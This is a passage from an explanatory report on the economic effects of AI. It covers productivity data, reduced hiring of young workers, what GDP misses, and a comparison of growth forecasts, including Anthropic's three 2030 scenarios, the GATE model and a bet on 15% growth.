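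Bontadini and colleagues argue that AI is already visible in these statistics, but they accept that linking the acceleration to AI needs further research. Economists at the Federal Reserve are more sceptical. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI's effect on productivity still looks small and that the recent improvement probably began for reasons that predate generative AI. Official data can't settle the disagreement because the Bureau of Labor Statistics captures AI only as part of software capital (Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond, *AI and the rise of software investment*, 2026). The executives' answers are imprecise, but they are the better evidence of generative AI's effect on ordinary firms.

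### Fewer openings for young people

The clearest signs of an effect on jobs are among people early in their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of US workers. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared how employment changed for different age groups. They also compared workers within the same firm, so that a bad year for a whole company would not look like an effect of AI.

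*No Widespread Displacement* reports that by August 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The gap is relative, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared. If their peers' employment had grown by 10%, for example, a fall of about 11% in the exposed group would have produced the same gap.

In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), the Banque de France found a similar pattern in hiring. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations with more exposure to AI than in those with less, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Most employees stay from one year to the next, so a firm can hire far fewer people for some time before its workforce shrinks much. These findings also fit the executives' expectation that most job losses will come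 from reduced hiring.

Canadian evidence suggests that AI does not explain every drop in hiring. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Young people were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI. A weak economy can have this effect, since firms that stop expanding usually stop recruiting beginners first. The American and French comparisons partly account for the weak economy, but other factors may have reduced hiring in exposed occupations such as programming, including the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

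Call centres are a more direct test because chatbots can already do much of the work. The workforce data company Revelio Labs (2026) reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries around the time AI chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half the workers who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

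A 5.3% fall over nearly three years is modest for an occupation so suited to AI, and Revelio's timing evidence can't separate the effect of chatbots from other causes, such as customers using apps instead of phoning. The industry is also still growing in some places, such as the Philippines, where call centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to trade association figures reported by *The Straits Times*.

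Carollo and colleagues judge the overall effects on the US labour market to be small and somewhat mixed. The 19% gap is large for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, but they are a small part of the workforce.

### What GDP misses

GDP includes almost none of the benefit people get from free chatbot answers. The compute behind an answer adds to the cloud company's output, but the AI company pays for it and earns nothing from the user, so the gain and the cost cancel in the accounts.

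Economists can estimate the value of free services by asking people how much they would have to be paid to go without them for a month. Using this approach, Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that generative AI was worth $97 billion to Americans in 2024, an average of $98 a month for each of 82 million users. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* put the value at $172 billion a year by early 2026, or a little over half a percent of GDP. Some of this value may replace benefits people used to get from search engines, which GDP also mostly missed.

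GDP can also miss improvements in quality. Suppose a law firm uses AI to write contracts in half the time and halves its prices. Its clients get the same contracts, but statisticians may record a fall in output if they see only the lower revenue.

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) try to measure how quickly AI itself is improving. They imagine that all AI activity takes place on an island, whose "AI GDP" is the value of the AI services it sells and the new models it trains, minus the electricity and human labour it buys. They estimate that US AI GDP rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025.

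Adjusting for quality makes the growth look far faster. The price of AI output of a given quality fell by about 94% a year, so each year a dollar bought about 16 times as much as the year before. With this adjustment, AI GDP grew about 27-fold in each of the two years and reached $31 trillion in 2023 prices, more than the whole US economy produced in 2023. People would have bought far less AI at 2023 prices, and a household that gets 16 recipes for the price of one doesn't benefit 16 times as much. The figure is therefore a better measure of how much AI the country can produce than of how much it benefits.

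Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the improvement had passed into final goods and services, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They call this an upper bound and don't claim that official growth figures are far wrong today. They expect more output to go missing from official statistics if AI starts to replace human labour on a large scale. Earlier technologies such as the internet needed people's time and attention to be useful, which limited how much output could be missed.

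GDP can even fall when health improves. If a chatbot persuades someone to see a doctor early enough to avoid an operation, the patient is better off, but the hospital's output falls.

### A small effect or an early one?

If AI is raising productivity, the gains should be largest in industries whose work AI can do. Soto and colleagues therefore compare high-exposure industries, such as finance and information, with low-exposure ones, such as construction and transport. Productivity has grown faster in the exposed industries, but the differences between the groups have stayed fairly steady. A widening gap would be a sign of wider effects, although it could also have other causes.

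That comparison can detect a large effect much sooner than a small one. If the gap in yearly productivity growth normally varies by about 1.5 percentage points for reasons unrelated to AI, an AI effect of 3 points a year would stand out after about a year, and an effect of 1 point after nine years. The effect executives reported, a tenth of a point a year, would take 900 years to stand out. The gap hasn't widened, which is evidence against a very large effect so far but doesn't rule out a small one.

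Asking the same executives again would give a quicker answer. If the 1.4% gain they expect arrives evenly, they should report nearly 0.5% for the first year, more than they reported for the previous three years combined. If they report another tenth of a point and still expect large gains soon, the effect is more likely to be small. If gains grew mainly at firms that had used AI heavily for several years, that would suggest the effect is still at an early stage, because other firms could follow.

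Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, propose tracking both the share of national income that goes to AI capital and the price of using that capital. If the income share rises while the price falls, use is growing faster than the price is falling. Statisticians would need to separate sales to ordinary firms from sales to AI companies, because a laboratory spending investors' money on training can raise the income share without benefiting firms in other industries.

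To test whether AI is replacing young workers, researchers could link payroll records to each employer's output. If it is, firms that hire fewer young workers should produce as much as similar firms while employing fewer people. If their output falls along with their hiring, the cause may be weak demand, or managers may have cut the jobs before AI could do the work.

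## How large do forecasters expect the effect to be?

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth range from less than 0.1 to 30 extra percentage points a year. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen forecasts from 2023 to 2025, twelve of them below 3 points. The other two come from models in which AI eventually does nearly all work. Even forecasters who use the same calculation can get results that differ tenfold, because they disagree about the inputs.

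### Four numbers multiplied together

Economists at Anthropic published a model of the US economy up to 2030 in September 2026. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is roughly

labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of those tasks done with AI × gain per use.

In the middle scenario of three, workers receive 60% of income, AI affects 30% of tasks by the start of 2030, and people use it for 40% of those tasks. Each use raises productivity by 57%, or 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying these gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%.

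If people used equally capable AI for only 20% of the affected tasks, the gain would be 1.6%. To make up for the lower use, AI would have to raise productivity by 146% each time it was used, instead of 57%. Slow adoption could therefore cancel out large advances in a laboratory's research.

Daron Acemoglu of MIT used the same kind of formula in 2024 and predicted a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put in different numbers and got 6.8%. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out their inputs.

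| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could do | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences all shift the estimate in the same direction and together produce a gap of about tenfold. Differences in the share of tasks AI could do account for nearly half of that gap on a logarithmic scale, and differences in the share worth automating account for another third.

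Acemoglu's first two inputs now look low for a ten-year forecast. Anthropic's measure of how people use Claude at work already put the affected share of tasks at 14% in late 2025, though it defines exposure differently. His 23% figure comes from the study of computer vision behind Brookings' bakery example, so it includes training costs that general-purpose models have largely removed. Acemoglu has a stronger case for caution about the cost saving. The early trials covered tasks with clear measures of success, and he expects smaller gains where success depends on context, such as diagnosing a cough or hiring the right candidate. Allowing for these harder tasks lowers his forecast to 0.53%. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* adds that, in his account, workers displaced by AI move into this harder work, where AI helps them little.

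Aghion and Bunel also made a forecast from historical precedents. They estimate that AI would add 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched the US digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and 1.3 points if it matched electrification in 1920s Europe. Those figures are fairly close to their formula's 0.68 points a year, but they depend mostly on which precedent is chosen.

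Forecasters also disagree about how much each use of AI raises productivity. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, compares Acemoglu's estimate with one from Anthropic's data on Claude conversations. In both, AI affects work that accounts for 18% to 20% of wages, but the resulting productivity gains differ by a factor of about 16. In experiments, AI makes people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast at a task, whereas the usage data imply 9 to 12 times. People bring Claude the tasks that suit it, so the usage data probably overstate the gain on an average task. Korinek and colleagues work for Anthropic but start from lower gains of 35% to 57%, close to the experimental results.

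None of this arithmetic includes faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that the biggest problem with Acemoglu's paper, because he claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but dismisses the effect through research in a sentence. This is a fair objection to the paper's scope, but it doesn't show that the missing effect would be large within ten years.

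### Three scenarios for 2030

Anthropic's model applies the formula to three sets of assumptions and adds investment, wages and unemployment. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales, professional and office jobs, which employ 62% of US workers, and capable robots don't arrive before 2030. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the work that AI doesn't do limits output.

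| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
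| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year and unemployment would stay at 3.8%. The modest scenario produces about the same gain in total factor productivity in a few years as Acemoglu expected over ten. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have without AI, and nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital.

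All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI affected 14% of tasks and people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of the economy's tasks. By the start of 2030, that share has to reach 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. The extreme scenario would require a 21-fold rise in three and a half years, which is very fast compared with the adoption data, even if agents can install themselves.

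Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save, then put the answers into the model. In the median result, GDP was 8.6% higher than it would be without AI, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ranged from about 3% to about 19%.

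The survey is weaker evidence than that match suggests. Respondents did not forecast GDP, and their answers about AI's abilities varied with the question. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of eight listed tasks by 2030, which the model converts to 71% of cognitive work. But when workers in cognitive jobs estimated how much of their own working time AI could take over, the median was 27%. Using that figure would put the share of all tasks AI could take over below the modest scenario's 20%.

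The authors work for Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the subject. Anton Korinek and Peter McCrory are economists there, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. Charles Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026. He had finished his more cautious journal article on AI and growth before the company approached him, according to the disclosure in *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese translation. Outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft of the model, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse it. Some said the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*.

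### The capital behind the extra GDP

GDP rises by much more than TFP in these scenarios because AI makes capital more profitable and people invest more. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI. If the elasticity of output with respect to capital is about 0.4, the extra capital adds roughly 5% to output, on top of the 3% from TFP. In the extreme scenario, extra capital contributes more to the rise in GDP than TFP does.

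The extreme scenario is hard to believe by 2030 because of the investment it would require. Its capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been without AI. Capital is worth about 3.5 years of GDP in the model, so the extra capital is worth nearly two years of GDP, or about $66 trillion. To accumulate that much between mid-2026 and 2030, the country would have to add about $19 trillion a year, more than three times its total investment today. Some of the money could come from abroad, but the equipment would still have to be built. Even the substantial scenario needs about $4.6 trillion a year on top of ordinary investment.

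The model assumes that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what capital earns, rather than working out how much people save. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would produce less capital than this. They chose a high value because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can build in a year or two and finance with money from around the world. They also report results for other values.

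| Rise in capital for each 1% rise in what it earns | GDP, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% (main version) | +8.3% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +9.1% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

If capital accumulates slowly, the same AI produces a smaller boom, and wages are lower than they would be without AI. Workers lose tasks to machines, but equipment is scarce, so the machines stay expensive and the equipment's owners collect most of the gain.

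The model also leaves largely unexplained who would buy the extra output. Diane Coyle argues in Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) that nearly all economic studies of AI share this focus on supply, and that few examine what people would want the higher productivity for. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that, in their model, unemployed office workers can't cause further job losses by spending less, although this could easily happen with unemployment at 12%.

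### Why research adds so little by 2030

The research channel in Anthropic's model is surprisingly weak. It uses the same ideas equation as the feedback models, with

growth rate of ideas = ν · R · A^(−2.86),

where A is the stock of ideas, R is spending on research and ν is a constant.

Research spending is the same share of GDP at any given date with or without AI, so AI raises it only by making the economy larger. By 2030 in the extreme scenario, AI raises both GDP and research input by 32% (0.28 on a logarithmic scale). The stock of ideas then grows by about 2% a year instead of 1.67%. Because this increase is small and most of the extra research comes in the last year or two, the stock is only 0.6% higher than it would have been without AI. If research input stayed 32% higher permanently, the stock would eventually be 10% higher, but that would take decades.

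Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of this channel is probably a lower bound. In their model, new ideas make workers more productive but never help AI take over more tasks, so it leaves out the feedback loop in which research leads to more automation and automation speeds up research. The model also stops in 2030, before slower effects could build up. It therefore can't produce the explosive growth in the feedback model Korinek co-wrote with Davidson, Halperin and others. More than one outside reviewer thought Anthropic might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

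The small result comes mainly from the assumption about research input. If automated researchers raised R tenfold, the stock of ideas would grow by about 15% in a single year under the same equation. Benjamin Jones's model of research suggests this would be hard, because machines would have to take over more than half of researchers' tasks to make progress ten times as fast. But the 0.6% figure is of very little use for predicting what would happen if they did.

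Automated AI research plays a larger role elsewhere in the model, as part of the productivity gain per use. The economists choose this input by hand and treat it as already including any gains from AI improving itself. According to Anthropic's summary, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The economists can use the model to work out what would follow if automated research made AI much better, but not to estimate whether that will happen.

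The first-order formula at least separates the effect of better AI from that of wider use. Starting from the substantial scenario, raising the gain per use from 57% to the extreme scenario's 123% increases the TFP gain from 3.2% to 5.8%. Raising AI's reach and adoption to their extreme values instead increases the TFP gain to 8.1%. An AI laboratory can influence the gain per use, reach and adoption, but it has the least control over adoption.

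### Five conditions for double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas answer "Probably not." They accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced Imas as director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind and a professor at the University of Chicago. Moll was among the reviewers of Anthropic's draft.

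A baseline of 4–5% annual growth is not pessimistic, since growth of 4.7% a year would double the economy in 15 years, while 2% would make it about a third larger. At 16.6% a year, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times after 30. Moll and Imas suggest estimating how rich people are likely to be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. This is good advice for anyone who finds 15% a year easy to imagine, though the estimate still depends on what they expect AI to be able to do.

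They agree that standard growth theory permits an explosion. If machines did all the work, output would simply be a constant multiple of the capital stock, and growth would be

saving rate × output per dollar of capital − depreciation.

If people saved 30% of output, each dollar of capital produced a dollar of output a year, and capital depreciated by 5% a year, the economy would grow by 25% a year. At today's ratio of about $3.50 of capital per dollar of annual output, it would grow by less than 4%. Explosive growth therefore requires much more output from each dollar of capital, as well as full automation.

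Moll and Imas list five conditions that would all have to hold for double-digit growth.

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce, instead of shifting their money to personal services, land and other things that stay scarce.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
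5. AI automates research and development, and technology advances explosively as a result.

The first condition has the most evidence against it so far, because most firms that use AI apply it to only a few kinds of work. The second restates the cost disease. The fourth seems less important than the others. Attacks would have to cost the United States about $1.5 trillion in lost output to reduce growth from 15% to 10% for a year.

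The fifth condition may not be necessary for a temporary boom. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% while the stock of ideas barely changes, because AI takes over existing work so quickly. That growth would fade once AI had taken over most of the work it could do, so continued double-digit growth would still need something like the fifth condition. Even the temporary boom probably needs automated AI research to produce such capable systems.

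A list of necessary conditions can also make an outcome look less likely than it is if readers treat the conditions as independent. The five here are related, since AI good enough to automate most jobs would probably also be good at research, and firms would be keen to invest in it. If each condition had an 80% chance, all five would hold together more often than the third of the time that independence implies.

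Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI expect too much because they extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy. Someone whose programming job has changed completely, for example, might expect the same in nursing. Economists can expect too little, because US growth has stayed near 2% a year for so long. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may differ less in their views of AI than in the beliefs they started with, which would explain why years of argument have changed so few minds.

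### The case for faster growth

Moll and Imas also collect predictions of large effects. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that it could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. The top of Amodei's range is close to the extreme scenario from Anthropic's own economists, who don't say how likely that scenario is.

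The theoretical case for explosive growth depends on full automation, the point at which standard growth models predict it. In a Stanford GSB (2026) podcast, Charles Jones said that robots good enough for full automation might take a decade to build, even with AI's help. In his journal article, he expects the future to fall between an AI boom and business as usual, and says growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links.

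In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu argued on historical grounds that growth could speed up. Growth is much faster now than before the industrial revolution, and farming societies probably grew faster than hunter-gatherers, so another acceleration would fit the long record. Many countries have also managed double-digit growth while catching up with richer ones. This is an imperfect precedent, because those countries could import existing machines and methods, but it shows that an economy can build and reorganise at that speed, at least if it saves as much as China did.

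Very fast growth may not require full automation either. In GATE, an Epoch AI model, world output grows by more than 20% a year when AI does only 30% of economically useful tasks, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*. Growth above 30% requires AI to do about 50–70% of them. GATE's default elasticity of substitution, about 0.61, helps explain the result. At that value, if AI can do unlimited amounts of 30% of tasks and the displaced workers move to the rest, output can rise up to 2.5-fold. That is 20% growth a year if spread over five years, or about 9% if spread over ten.

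AI also does 30% of all tasks in Anthropic's extreme scenario, yet GDP is only 32% higher. The scenario has a lower elasticity, AI raises productivity by 123% per use instead of making the work unlimited, and displaced workers struggle to find new jobs. The effect on GDP can therefore differ widely between models in which AI does the same share of tasks.

With its default settings, GATE predicts that the world economy will be growing by 30% a year by 2035. Ege Erdil, its lead author, has said that he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. He expects growth that fast to take longer and doesn't fully trust the model. Erdil has since co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary work, so he has no commercial reason to play down AI.

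Erdil was still fairly cautious in a November 2026 debate, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. On that timetable, AI could become superhuman at research years before it took over most physical and personal work, and its superhuman research might have little effect on GDP in the meantime.

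Earlier forecasters gave similar odds. In a pilot study that METR published in 2025, experts gave about a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and experienced general forecasters gave under 10%. The study was small and its participants had not seen the AI agents of 2026, so it is useful mainly as a record of what people expected before AI took on much of the work at AI companies.

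### A bet on 15%

In August 2026, five people, not including Imas, bet on the disagreement. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within any one-year period up to the end of 2033. Otherwise, Moll and Andrew Ho win. MacAskill's side stakes $60,000 and Moll's side stakes $240,000.

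The bet compares each quarter's GDP per person with the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a recovery from a deep recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. Anthropic's extreme scenario would be barely enough to settle the bet in 2030, with GDP per person growing by about 16%.

At odds of four to one, betting on such growth makes sense for people who think its chance is above 20%, and betting against it makes sense for people who think its chance is below 20%. The bet doesn't show how far either side's estimate is from 20%. People betting on fast growth may also need to think it is a good deal likelier than 20%, because their winnings would be worth less to them if everyone had just become much richer. This matters less for MacAskill, because any winnings of his would go to charity.

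The bet also can't test Moll and Imas's own baseline, because Moll wins if growth is 1%, 5% or even 14%, which would be about three times the baseline. Several smaller bets, at 3%, 5% and 10%, would show much more about what each side expects.

### The forecasts by assumption

The table lists the assumptions behind the main forecasts. In its last column, the figures from Acemoglu and from Aghion and Bunel are one-off rises in TFP, while those from the other models are GDP growth. The table leaves out Jones and Tonetti, whose cautious forecast combines an even lower elasticity of 0.3 with automation at its historical pace. GATE and the model by Davidson and colleagues don't treat adoption as a separate step, so in both, AI starts doing a task roughly when it becomes able to.

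| Forecast | Automation: tasks AI can do | Adoption: share of those done with AI | Substitution between tasks | Capital supply | Research feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% of GDP | 23% | Not in the formula | Not in the formula | None | TFP up 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% of GDP | 50% | Not in the formula | Not in the formula | None | TFP up 6.8% in ten years |
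| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% by 2030 | 20% | 0.5 | Responsive | Weak | 2.4% growth |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% by 2030 | 40% | 0.5 | Responsive | Weak | 5.4% growth |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% by 2030 | 60% | 0.5 | Responsive | Weak | 15.4% growth |
| GATE | Rises with compute, to most tasks within two decades | No separate step | 0.61 | Compute investment can pass 10% of world GDP | Ideas respond to research but get harder to find | 30% world growth by 2035 |
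| Davidson and colleagues, main simulation | All software research, 5% of other work | No separate step | 1 | Extra output buys more computers | Strong, across sectors | Output becomes infinite within six years |
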